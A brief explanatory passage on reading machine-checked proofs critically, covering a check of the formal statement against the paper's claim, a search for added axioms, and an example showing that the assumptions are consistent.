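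A reader of a machine-checked proof still has to compare the formal statement with the claim in the paper's title and look for any axioms the researchers added. It also helps if the researchers give an example that satisfies all the assumptions, which shows that the assumptions don't contradict each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a proof checker will accept a theorem with contradictory assumptions even though it applies to nothing.
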